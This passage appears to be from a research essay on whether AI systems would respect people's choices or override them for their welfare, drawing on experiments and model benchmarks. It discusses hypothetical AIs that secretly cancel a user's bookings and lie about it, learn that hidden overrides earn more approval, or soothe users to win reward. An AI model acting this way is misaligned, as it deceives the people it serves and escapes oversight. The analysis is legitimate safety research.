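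An AI might also decide that the climber can't really mean what she says, because it conflicts with everything she has said before. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska warns against this inference in *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism*. She discusses a patient called Lazaroff, whose choice contradicted the values he professed and who, according to the doctor and writer Atul Gawande, chose badly. Jaworska argues that a choice against one's own values can still come from caring about something, and may then deserve the highest protection against paternalism. The contradiction alone therefore doesn't show that such a patient has bypassed his own autonomy, or that overruling him takes nothing from him.

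Suppose the climber has written in her letters for twenty years that no mountain is worth dying for, and she books the winter route anyway. The AI can't tell from the letters whether she has made a mistake or cares about this climb in a way her stated principles never captured. It could point out the contradiction and ask her what changed.

### Letting the AI decide

The climber could save a lot of trouble by giving the AI one broad permission to run her life. Freundt and colleagues found that some people would rather not choose, and an AI that refused to decide for anyone would be overruling them too.

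Broad permission is risky because people can't foresee what it covers. Pistilli and Trevelin discuss a voice actor who lets a company use his recordings for audiobooks. The system trained on them could also make political endorsements or give financial advice in his voice, which he never agreed to. Withdrawing his consent would also be hard, because removing the recordings' influence may mean retraining the system. Similarly, permission to manage the climber's bookings does not cover secretly losing one.

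Delegating also lets the delegate make a choice whose result the person has to live with. Perrier measures the gap between them as the difference between how the delegate values an outcome and how good it is for the person. If the AI passes work on to a booking agent, any difference between the agent's aims and the AI's is added to that gap. The climber might have agreed to the AI's priorities without knowing that the agent had priorities of its own.

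In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines everyone delegating their decisions to an AI that acts in their best interests. People who decide for themselves get worse results, so they do it less and less and become less able to. Institutions come to prefer the AI's decisions. Humanity ends up under a kind of conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who can't. Krook thinks no reward could make up for this.

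Krook's main argument is an analogy with American slavery, whose defenders claimed that enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. That is a good reason to distrust an AI's reports of how contented the people in its care look. It does not show that nobody could be happy after handing over decisions, and enslaved people had never agreed to be enslaved. Krook's stronger point is that delegating decisions can erode the conditions that made the delegation valid. Someone who has forgotten how to plan a journey, and whose employer only deals with people's AIs, can't easily go back to managing without one.

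Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choices. A milder version of that rule would suit the climber. She could let the AI decide almost anything, as long as the permission had limits, expired unless she renewed it, and left her a workable way to live without the AI. Someone other than the AI should ask her about renewing it.

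The right to change her mind is complicated by the fact that people sometimes want to bind themselves. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If the AI always follows her latest request, she can't use it to resist temptation, but if it always holds her to the original one, she can never lift the restriction.

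Odysseus's order to his crew was easier to follow, because he knew what would distort his judgement and roughly when it would stop. Alice's order has no end date, and she might have recovered since she gave it. Mr R.'s remark that he would never prefer death is an even weaker reason to keep him on the ventilator. He was telling his wife what he expected to feel, and he didn't ask anyone to ignore him if he later felt differently.

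Alice and the AI could agree in advance on how she can cancel their arrangement, perhaps by repeating the request after a day. The delay would keep her from cancelling because of a brief craving, but she could still cancel if she had really changed her mind. This would work only if the AI didn't try to influence her during the delay. In one version of the story, training rewards the AI for Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, so she ends up eating badly but completely satisfied.

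## Whether training would teach an AI that care includes choice

Alice's AI learned to soothe her because soothing her earned the reward. Suppose its developers had instead rewarded it for helping people, as judged by human raters. "Helping" could still mean doing what is good for someone or helping her do what she has decided to do. Usually the same action does both. If the climber asks the AI to book an early train to her physiotherapist, booking it is good for her and carries out her decision, so an AI rewarded for it could learn either meaning.

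### Two ideas that earn almost the same reward

Suppose developers train an AI on 1,000 requests for help, and raters judge what it does each time (the numbers are invented). In 950 of the requests, the person's choice is also best for her welfare, and raters approve when the AI carries it out. In the other 50, her choice conflicts with her welfare. Raters approve of the AI overriding her choice to protect her in 30 of these, for example by cancelling a dangerous booking, and want it to do as she asked in the remaining 20.

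| What the AI does | 950 easy cases | 30 conflicts where raters want an override | 20 conflicts where raters want deference | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes welfare and ignores choice | 950 | 30 | 0 | 980 |
| Always defers to choice | 950 | 0 | 20 | 970 |
| Overrides exactly when raters would | 950 | 30 | 20 | 1,000 |

Both simple ideas lead to the same action in the easy cases and earn the same reward, so another 10,000 easy cases would not favour either one. Only the 50 conflict cases matter, and in those these raters slightly favour the idea that ignores choice. If raters approve of overriding in a share p of n conflict cases, the idea that ignores choice wins approval in (2p − 1)n more cases than the other. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, that is 10 more cases.

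The rule in the last row would score even higher, but many rules could earn the same score. Suppose that in all 30 override cases the person was in mortal danger, didn't know it, and never complained afterwards. An AI could then score 1,000 by overriding people whose choices might kill them, people who don't know the risks, or people who are unlikely to complain. The climber knows the risks of her winter route, so an AI that overrides only uninformed people would let her go. An AI that had learned either of the other rules might lose her permit on purpose, since the route could kill her and she won't complain about something she never discovers.

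There may also be no rule that separates the approved overrides from the rest. Perhaps the raters approved of 30 overrides because 60 percent of them are cautious people who approve of every override, while the others approve of none. In that case nothing about the person or her choice predicts the verdict. An AI that couldn't tell who was rating it would win the most approval by overriding every time, so training would favor ignoring choice.

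Scores don't determine what a network learns, though. The language models that judged sentence pairs by their shared words had learned an easy cue, and an AI might likewise learn whichever idea of helping is easier. This could favour deference, because the climber usually says what she wants in her request, whereas the AI has to estimate what is good for her. Shard theory also suggests that an AI could learn both ideas. If reward strengthens whatever was active at the time, both would grow stronger in the 950 easy cases, and both might end up substantially influencing what the AI does. It would then give people's choices some weight, but nobody could tell from the scores how much.

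Training would make the AI look more respectful of people's choices than it is, because raters can only judge what they notice. If the AI secretly overrode people in the 20 cases where raters wanted it to defer, and raters caught only 12 of these overrides, ignoring choice would earn approval in 988 cases instead of 980. The AI would also learn that hidden overrides earn more approval than open ones.

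An AI in training may also know little about the people it helps. An AI that cared only about the climber's welfare would often do as she asked because she knew better than it did what was good for her. Those episodes would be counted among the 950 easy cases and look like respect for her choices. Once the AI knew her well enough to disagree, some of them would become conflict cases, and it would start overriding her without any change in its values. Good behavior while an AI knows little about people is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave once it knew more.

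Developers could train on more cases where a person's welfare and choice conflict. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 requests were conflicts. If raters approved of overriding the person's choice in 60 percent of them, an AI that ignored choice would score 800 and one that deferred to it would score 700. If raters approved in only 10 percent, the scores would be 550 and 950. Adding conflicts teaches the AI more firmly whatever its raters already believe, so the result depends largely on how ordinary people treat one another's choices.

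### What people do when they can overrule a stranger

*Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Each participant, or "spectator", decided whether to intervene in a stranger's choice between a safe $4 and a gamble with an equal chance of paying $10 or nothing. The experimenters told the spectator that the stranger was wrong about the odds and would therefore take the gamble, but would prefer the $4 if he knew the true odds. They carried out one in five of the spectators' decisions with real money.

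Some spectators could correct the stranger's mistake by telling him the odds, while others could only take the choice away and give him the $4. Both interventions would leave him with the option he would prefer if he understood the odds, so a spectator who cared only about results should have been equally willing to do either.

In the first experiment, with 8,004 spectators, one group could give a stranger information, while another could not inform him but could take his choice away. When the stranger had miscalculated the odds, 85.9 percent of the first group informed him, but only 33.5 percent of the second group took the choice away. When someone had misinformed him, the figures were 87.5 percent and 30.0 percent. Most of the second group therefore let him make a mistake they could have prevented. Republicans behaved much like the other spectators.

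Bartling and colleagues call removing the choice a "hard" intervention, but it isn't hard paternalism in Dworkin's sense, because the stranger was misinformed. If most people won't overrule a mistaken stranger, they might be even more reluctant to overrule someone who understands her choice.

A second experiment, with 6,033 new spectators, helps explain the reluctance. One group had to choose for the stranger between the $4 and the gamble, and 69.8 percent gave him the $4. In the other groups, 35.4 percent took the choice away and 82.5 percent gave information. Each spectator made only one decision, so these percentages come from different people. Bartling and colleagues combine them by assuming that no spectator picks an option she considers worse for both the stranger's welfare and his freedom.

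On that assumption, the 35.4 percent who took the choice away thought the $4 was better for the stranger and were willing to impose it. Another 34.4 percent (69.8 − 35.4) also thought it was better but would not take away his choice. The 17.5 percent who withheld the information must have thought the gamble was better for him. The remaining 12.7 percent thought the gamble was better but informed him anyway. The 34.4 percent and the 12.7 percent, together about 47 percent of the spectators, gave his freedom some weight of its own, while about 53 percent seem to have cared only about the result.

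If raters approved of overrides as rarely as these spectators carried them out, they would approve of about 17 in 50 conflicts. That would change the result of the invented example, with ignoring choice scoring 967 and deferring 983. This is encouraging, but deciding whether to overrule a stranger over a few dollars is quite different from judging an AI that stopped someone from dying. Raters may be far more willing to approve when a life is at stake, or far less willing when an AI overrules someone.

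An AI that learned from these spectators would also learn to inform people before doing anything else. That would help the climber on the day after the avalanche, but the AI would not learn what to do once she has heard the news and still wants to go.

### Restricting people by one's own standards

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied what people do about choices they disapprove of. Their 2020 working paper of the same title describes sessions in Cologne with 303 "choice architects", who decided which payments a stranger could choose from. One menu had three options: 15 euros in six months; 2 euros that day and 9 in six months; or 4 euros that day and 2 in six months. Taking money early was very expensive. The architects could remove any options as long as they left one.

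Architects who thought an option was foolish could leave it on the menu with a warning, or write the stranger a message, instead of removing it. Even so, they removed the least patient option 32.7 percent of the time and the most patient one 5.1 percent of the time. About 38 percent of the architects never removed anything. The stranger ranked all three options without knowing which were still available, much like the climber when she fills in an application that the AI has already decided to lose.

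In 65 percent of the cases where architects had removed something, they said the shorter menu was better for the stranger. One had wanted "to protect him from himself". Economists often defend such restrictions by arguing that money available today tempts people away from what they really want. Ambuehl and colleagues checked whether the architects were worried about this temptation by looking at choices where every payment came a week later. The architects expected strangers to choose more patiently in that case, but removed options about as often as before. They evidently disapproved of impatience itself, so they were correcting the strangers' goals and not just how they pursued them.

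In another version, each payment was in two currencies instead of at two dates, and the experimenters set a private exchange rate for each stranger. An architect had no reason to disapprove of anyone's exchange rate. The share of decisions in which architects restricted the menu and called the restriction helpful fell from 26.0 to 11.7 percent.

The architects based their ideas about what was good for strangers largely on their own preferences. Ambuehl and colleagues found that architects who chose patiently for themselves imposed more patience on others. If architects had been trying to protect others from a weakness they saw in themselves, the least patient would have imposed the most patience. Architects also wrongly assumed that strangers would choose much as they did. Patient and impatient architects expected their restrictions to affect people about equally often, although the patient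 ones set stricter limits. A patient architect could therefore block more people than she expected to. Political views also followed personal habits, with lighter drinkers more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

The American results hint at the same thing. In the group that had to assign an outcome, spectators who disliked risk were the most likely to choose the $4 and those who liked risk were the least likely, although they all knew which option the stranger would prefer.

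This is a problem for anyone training an AI on people's judgements. Most raters have never wanted to climb a mountain in winter. If they judge the lost permit by asking what they would want for themselves, many will approve of it, and the AI may learn to treat cautious people's tastes as what is good for everyone. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because the climber would still be in the minority. The AI would be most likely to override people whose lives differ most from its raters' lives, who are also the people who most need their choices respected.

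The architects paid some attention to what strangers wanted. In one condition, they read how each stranger described himself, and they let impatient people who were happy to be impatient take more money early than impatient people who often regretted their decisions. An AI that learned from them would probably give people's own attitudes some weight, but not enough to let everyone choose.

### Whether ordinary kindness would carry over

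Christiano and Soares disagreed in their 2023 exchange about a closely related question, whether an AI with a very small amount of kindness would treat people well by those people's own standards.

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring, at least a little, that weaker creatures get what they want. He thinks people have some of this kindness towards cows. They may like having cows in a field, but some also care what the actual cows want, and try not to do things the cows would find perverse if they understood them. Soares calls this attitude "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" has too many other associations. A "pico-pseudokind" AI would spend a trillionth of its resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want.

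Christiano objects to the claim that kindness is a fluke of human evolution, though he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. Yudkowsky had offered about ten reasons why humans turned out kind, such as their need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that if many separate causes each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have some of them or similar ones. He thinks causes that would apply to AI are easy to list. For example, developers train AI to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and a good way for it to earn reward is to be kind to people, or at least appear so.

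Christiano accepts one opposing argument. Evolution shaped human kindness before humans were clever enough to reason around it, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. He thinks this matters only if kindness puts the AI at a disadvantage during training, but he agrees that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious disadvantage.

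That concession matters for the 1,000 requests. In all of them, raters would reward most of what people call kindness, such as being helpful and considerate. But in 30 of the 50 conflict cases, the AI would lose approval by leaving people's decisions to them. Training could therefore preserve kindness in general and still weaken the part of it that protects choice.

Soares mainly disputes what an AI's kindness would involve. An AI could satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, inferring what they want from their behavior, or predicting what they would want if they were wiser, and he expects most of these to end badly. If it granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would survive. Teenagers often hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit themselves to one permanently if they could. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether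 the baby should grow up. Humans handle such cases in one particular way, and Soares sees no reason why an AI would come to handle them the same way.

Most of these examples are about deferring too much, so they count against the AI that always defers. They don't show that an AI should overrule the climber, who is neither a baby nor a teenager with unlimited power. Soares argues that doing right by people takes judgement about which of their preferences to follow, and an AI could get that wrong by deferring too much or too little.

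Christiano's best reply is that ordinary helpers consult people and leave room for self-determination. An AI that did the same could avoid the worst outcomes without a correct theory of preferences. He thinks a few utilitarians might "help" people in ways those people considered as bad as murder, but that this is unusual. Another participant added that someone who is afraid of ruining a creature's life can leave it alone, and a third suggested that strict non-intervention is the simplest form of pseudokindness. On this last view, talking about preferences is part of the problem, because it encourages the helper to look for improvements instead of offering acceptable options without manipulating anyone.

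Soares answers that even kind humans would interfere with creatures they care about. He imagines people meeting a young alien species and being able to grant its wishes, let it mature undisturbed, or teach it the meaning of friendship. He guesses they would choose the last. He thinks people who care about weaker creatures also want to influence what those creatures become, and that an AI's care would probably include a similar wish, but with different ends in mind.

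The experiments on paternalism partly support both of them. Most spectators wouldn't take away a stranger's choice even to correct a mistake, which fits Christiano's picture of ordinary kindness. The architects in Cologne had an easy way to make strangers more patient, and about a third of the time they used it when they could have given advice instead. That supports the other side. On whether people's idea of helping includes choice, the evidence favours Christiano, since about half of the American spectators gave weight to freedom. But an AI could also learn from the other half a kind of care that leaves out choice.

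The comparison also favors humans, because none of these people had much power. An architect could remove at most two options from a menu. People might interfere more with one another if they could do it secretly, without losing anything by it, and with good reason to think they were right. An AI could therefore copy human attitudes faithfully and still behave worse than the humans it learned from.

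### Whether the idea would survive reflection

Habryka thinks an AI might begin with something close to human kindness and lose it later. He finds it plausible, though unlikely overall, that an AI of roughly human ability would value what existing people want. But "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" relies on concepts such as "agent", "existing" and "preferences", and he suspects that a much wiser mind would find all of them confused. Such an AI might be able to copy minds, edit their memories and create slightly altered versions of them, which would make it unclear whose preferences it should respect.

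Habryka thinks an AI could come to see human preferences the way modern people see gods. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that future people do nothing for the gods in the sky or for the spirits that make plants grow. Those future people have stopped believing that gods are something one can help, but they haven't become cruel or given up part of their values. Similarly, Habryka thinks an AI might prefer to be kind to some idealised version of a human that actual humans would barely recognise.

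The AI might stop seeing the climber as a single person with a decision to make. It might see only a collection of moods and habits, some drawing her to the summit and others toward warmth, and conclude that there is no decision to respect. That would be a more radical loss than giving her choice too little weight. But the argument is weaker than it might seem, because discovering that a person is complicated isn't much like discovering that a god doesn't exist. People have learned a great deal about how inconsistent human minds are, and most still think a surgeon needs a patient's consent.

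A participant in the exchange replied more directly that agents won't reflect in a way they can foresee will lead somewhere they would find horrifying, so an AI with any kindness at the start would steer its own development towards something recognisably kind. Habryka answered that the process would horrify him but not the AI, because the AI wouldn't share his assumptions about how to think through moral questions. He said something similar already happens between people. Some of his acquaintances have reasoned their way to hedonistic utilitarianism and are comfortable with the conclusion, while he finds their reasoning deeply horrifying.

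Steering would protect choice only if the AI already valued it, a limit that also applies to Turner's similar argument about reflection. If his "niceness parameters" are as hard to get right as he fears, the AI's starting values might leave out choice without anyone noticing.

Some of these disagreements are empirical. Researchers can find out whether people consult those they help, and could repeat the Cologne and American experiments with higher stakes or with an AI in the architect's place. They can also give today's language models conflict cases and check whether a model's verdicts change when it thinks for longer or when someone asks it to examine its values. These studies would not show what a far more capable system would conclude about human preferences. It is just as hard to test Christiano's belief that humans, given enough time to reflect, would not get rid of nearly all their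 kindness to existing creatures.

Experiments can't settle what it means to treat someone well by her own standards. Christiano and Soares could agree about everything an AI would do for the baby and still disagree about whether the AI had given the baby what the baby wanted. Developers who rate an AI's behaviour in conflict cases answer the question of what counts as treating someone well each time they approve or disapprove, knowingly or not.

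## How current language models weigh well-being against autonomy

Some developers have published some guidance on how their models should weigh a person's well-being against her autonomy. OpenAI's is in the Model Spec, a rulebook for its models, and Anthropic's is in a constitution for its Claude models. Developers often use such documents to generate training examples, but a model can learn something other than what its developer wrote. So researchers have also tested what models do when a person's well-being conflicts with her choice.

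### What developers write down

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the principles in the Model Spec of February 2025 and in an older version of Claude's constitution. Its list for the Model Spec begins with "Maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users", followed by "Minimizing harm". Later rules tell models not to be condescending or patronising, but also to try to prevent imminent real-world harm. If the climber asked for help with her winter route, refusing could break the rule against condescension, and helping could break the rule about preventing harm. However, under the Model Spec, a model that thinks a user's plan works against the user's own goals should say so and then respect the user's final decision.

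Claude's older constitution was a list of instructions for choosing between two possible responses. One instruction was to choose the response that best supported "life, liberty, and personal security". This doesn't help with the climber, whose liberty and security conflict. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is more definite. If a user wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards her autonomy.

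Under either company's current approach, the AI should probably book the climber's flight, perhaps after telling her that it is worried. Under OpenAI's rule, this is because her final decision settles the matter, within the limits of its other rules, much as Darwall thinks the middle-aged daughter's refusal of broccoli should settle whether she eats it. Anthropic's approach instead gives her autonomy a lot of weight, though a grave enough danger could in principle outweigh it.

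### Well-being and autonomy in the same request

A user has decided to cash out their entire 401(k) (an American retirement account) to buy a food truck, and asks a language model to write the withdrawal letter and a launch plan. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote requests like this one, in which well-being conflicts with autonomy. A second model, Kimi K2.6, then scored how well each response preserved each value, from 0 to 100.

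The table shows the margin, which is the average difference between the two scores, for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. A negative margin means the second value scored higher. The last column shows how far Che and Wu could move the margin by editing the model's internal state.

| Conflict | Ordinary margin | Shift from editing |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being against autonomy | −71.6 | 78.0 |
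| Privacy against autonomy | −71.5 | 85.7 |
| Harmlessness against autonomy | −32.6 | 49.6 |
| Harmlessness against helpfulness | +2.9 | 71.3 |

By default, the model mostly did what users had decided and did little to protect them from the consequences. But the scoring makes the choice between well-being and autonomy look starker than it is. Che and Wu define well-being as protecting a person's long-term well-being "over their immediate wants", and the judge scored what a response provided and ignored its caveats. A model that wrote the letter and also warned the user about the tax bill would get little credit for the warning, even though many opponents of paternalism recommend telling people the facts and letting them decide.

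Che and Wu also tried to read the priority from inside the models. While a language model processes a request, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers called activations. For each pair of values, Che and Wu found the direction in these numbers that best predicted which value the response would favour. They then looked for a single axis that could stand in for all these directions, and gave every value a position on it. If z is where the model's current state falls on the axis, the predicted margin between well-being and autonomy is

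(position of well-being − position of autonomy) × z

Since every value has a position, the formula can predict the outcome for a pair without scored examples of that pair. Across five models, these predictions averaged between 0.69 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With some scored examples to tune the reading, Che and Wu could predict the outcome fairly well before the model wrote anything. In two of the models, these early predictions averaged about 0.85 to 0.87 over five pairs, including well-being against autonomy.

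The axis mainly separates helpfulness and autonomy from protective values such as privacy, harmlessness and well-being, and is worse at telling the protective values apart. These models may therefore represent respecting a user's decision in much the same way as doing what the user asks. The two usually go together in a chat, but the climber never asked the AI to leave her permit alone. A model that had learned only to carry out requests would have no reason to respect a decision that nobody had asked it to respect.

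In the editing experiments, pushing the activations one way or the other along the direction for well-being and autonomy shifted the average margin by 78 points. In a related test on eight pairs, pushing them along random directions shifted the margin by about 3 points. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can therefore change how much weight it gives to users' choices without retraining it.

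All five models are small and came out in 2024. Che and Wu tested the editing on only one of them, with about 20 requests per pair, and they do not claim to have found the mechanism the model itself uses to settle such conflicts.

### Rules for products and advice for people

Results from other studies seem mixed. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) asked models which values matter most in building AI systems and compared their answers with an earlier survey of Americans and AI practitioners. The models dated from 2024 and included o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. When asked to pick the five most important of twelve values, the eight most consistent models picked safety in 98 percent of runs and human autonomy in 12 percent.

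When safety and autonomy conflicted, the models consistently chose safety, whether the system was for medicine, banking, marketing or streaming. Both groups of people in the survey did too. The models also ranked safety above autonomy when they prioritized requirements for four systems based on real applications, such as a glucose monitor for people with diabetes. But when the models rated each value's importance on its own, they put autonomy last and safety second to last.

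These questions were about product design. A designer who puts safety first might add an alarm to the glucose monitor without overruling anyone, and safety features often protect other people as well as the user. The result does not show that a model would overrule a patient who had heard the alarm and decided to ignore it.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the opposite in personal advice. The study used 5,728 dilemmas posted in four Reddit advice forums. In one dilemma, the writer could move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option (here, fulfilment and stability), and the researchers sorted the values into four families. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash, models from 2024 and 2025, then had to choose one option in each dilemma without explaining why.

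For each pair of families, Chen and colleagues counted how often a model chose the option from each. All three models chose "Exploration & Growth", which includes autonomy, more often than "Security & Stability", which includes protecting one's own well-being. "Benevolence & Connection" was chosen least often.

Benevolence here means the writer's care for friends and relatives, so its low score does not show that the models cared little about the people they advised. Favoring growth also does not show that a model respects people's choices. The writers had asked for advice, and a model that tells everyone to leave the small town is promoting its own idea of a good life, even if that life is an independent one. Such a model might urge the climber's nervous friend to climb a mountain she would be happier avoiding.

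The models also favored security more often, and growth less often, on dilemmas from the women-focused forum than on those from the careers forum. The two forums had different dilemmas, so this does not necessarily mean that the models advised women more cautiously about the same problem.

Models may favour caution when they set rules for everyone and initiative when they advise one person. Comparing these studies cannot confirm this, because they used different models and defined autonomy differently. A fairer test would give one model the same conflict twice, once as rule-setter and once as adviser.

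### What goes along with care

Chiu and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 3,000 dilemmas in which the AI has to choose between two actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values behind each action. A value gains points when the model chooses an action labelled with it over the alternative, and the totals rank sixteen values for each model. "Care" covers promoting well-being and showing concern for others' welfare. "Freedom" covers independent choice and self-determination.

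Models differed substantially on both. Care ranked among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four were flagship models from around early 2025. In one dilemma, an AI that teaches creative writing is told to mark only technique, but notices that a student's essay contains a coded plea for help about trouble at home. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report this to human overseers, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

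The climber has more reason to worry about the behavior that accompanied Care. Actions that expressed Care were 1.98 times as likely as other actions to violate someone's privacy, and 1.69 times as likely to involve deception. Actions that expressed Freedom were less than half as likely as other actions to involve seeking power, and about a quarter as likely to violate privacy. An AI that reads the climber's letters to judge her state of mind, and then falsely tells her that her application went astray, would be both violating her privacy and deceiving her.

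Some of this pattern may come from the dilemmas themselves, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote them and labelled the values and risky behaviour. The numbers therefore partly reflect the kinds of stories it writes about caring, which may include many kind lies. The study gives some evidence that models can express care through actions that bypass the person they are trying to help, but it doesn't show that strengthening a model's care would make it more deceptive.

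Asking the models directly about their values would have been misleading. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked privacy fourteenth when they compared the names of values, but first when they chose between actions. For both models, the full rankings from the two methods were slightly to moderately opposed.

### When models answer in their own words

A model's priorities can also depend on whether it picks from a list or writes a reply. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2025) found that when models wrote replies to a simulated user, their priorities shifted from protective values, such as harmlessness, towards personal ones, such as the user's autonomy. A model might therefore put a climber's safety above her choice in a multiple-choice test, but still write her an itinerary when she asks for one.

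Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in early trials for *HumanAgencyBench* and decided to score only written replies. They tested 25 models, the newest of which were GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus from the summer of 2025, on six behaviours that they think support people's ability to shape their own future. They used 500 simulated requests to test each behaviour, and OpenAI's o3 model scored the replies.

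| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Going along with a user's unusual priorities | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% |
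| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

The test of value manipulation comes closest to the climber's situation. A user cares strongly about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. A low-scoring model steers the user towards the money. A model may treat a wish to climb a dangerous route in winter as nearly as odd as a love of palindromes. Meta's models averaged 56.2 percent on this test and Anthropic's 25.1 percent, the lowest of any developer, although Anthropic's models did best across the six behaviours combined.

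Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving major decisions to users, at 59.5 percent, while xAI's averaged 17.8 percent. A model can evidently tell a user that the decision is hers while pressing her to want something more conventional. Across all developers, models typically hesitated when a user faced a big decision, then recommended a course of action anyway.

Some of these tests reward slightly paternalistic behaviour. In the decision tests, users ask the model to decide for them, often because they are under stress, and say they will act on its answer. A model scores well by refusing, yet many people in Kassirer and colleagues' experiments preferred an expert who made a recommendation. A model also earns points for declining a relationship that a user wants, on the grounds that it might make the user dependent. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would want the model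 to agree, and they warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

The requests were also all single-turn and in English. The automatic scoring was fairly good for such a contested subject. o3's scores were closer to the average of the human raters' scores than individual raters' scores were to one another.

### Losing autonomy with the user's approval

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often real people lose control of their decisions, which tests with invented users cannot show. The study covered 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, about 60 percent of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Claude models classified the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages.

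"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for these harms. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those on software development.

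Some users told Claude that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude confirmed it with phrases such as "smoking gun". Others asked what to say to someone they were dating, sent Claude's messages with little or no change, and came back for the next one. A few later regretted sending them because the words did not sound like their own. Sharma and colleagues found signs that Claude had actually distorted users' beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and their actions in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

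Very little of this is paternalism. The model most often distorted reality by agreeing too readily, and it wrote messages because users asked for them. If the climber asks an AI what to text her partner about the trip and sends its words unchanged, the AI has not overridden her, though she may end up saying something she does not mean. When the model judged other people's characters or told users to end relationships, it came closer to making their decisions for them, but it still couldn't force anyone to comply.

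Secret interference would be hard to find this way. The climber falsely believes that her application was lost, so she meets the definition of disempowerment, but a transcript of her conversations with the AI might look normal.

The users' ratings are more relevant to the fear of an AI that takes over people's choices. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In a separate test, the researchers used a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer and can supply the reward during training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

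Training on short-term approval could therefore teach an AI that people like having it judge for them. The researchers acknowledge that some people may want to hand over decisions, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user knowingly delegated a decision or stopped noticing that there was one to make. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, since the people who leave feedback may have changed as well as the models.

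### From a chatbot's answers to a powerful AI's values

These studies measure the priorities a model expresses through what it writes or chooses in a test or a chat. An AI that ran much of the world's transport would have options that none of these models had. Qwen2.5-7B could refuse to write the letter about the food truck or argue against the plan, but it couldn't block the withdrawal.

In the earlier inequality, λ is the weight a model puts on choice. A model's behavior shows how large λ is only if the model cares about the person, expects intervening to do her good, and could intervene easily. If it still leaves her alone, λ is probably large. A model might write the letter because it greatly respects the user's decision, because it has no concern for the user's retirement, or because it habitually completes whatever task comes next.

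Some evidence suggests that models' priorities are stable. When Chiu and colleagues let three reasoning models think longer about the dilemmas, the models' rankings of values barely changed. Larger and smaller versions of the same model usually had similar rankings too. These results are only weak evidence against the fear that an AI might reason its way out of respecting people, because thinking longer about a dilemma is very different from examining one's own values and deciding whether to keep them.

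Other results suggest that training can change a model's priorities a lot. Within the Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Ministral families, versions of the same model differed greatly on values such as Care and Freedom, possibly because their developers had trained them differently. In HumanAgencyBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 percent for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet, about a generation newer, scored 12.7 percent.

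These studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier, and later models may behave differently. A more informative experiment would give a current model control of a simulated climber's bookings, a good reason to think her plan is dangerous, and a way to cancel it without her noticing. The climber would know the risks and have made up her mind. Researchers could then make cancelling easier and see whether the model did it more often. The results would still leave some doubt, because a capable model might recognise the test and behave better than it would with a real climber.

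## Objectives that protect people's choices directly

Nobody can be sure how much weight an AI that cares about people will give to their choices, so developers might give it a separate aim of keeping people in control of their own lives. It would help if the AI could pursue this aim without knowing what is good for anyone, because philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Researchers have tried to design such an aim mainly by using empowerment, a formal measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next.

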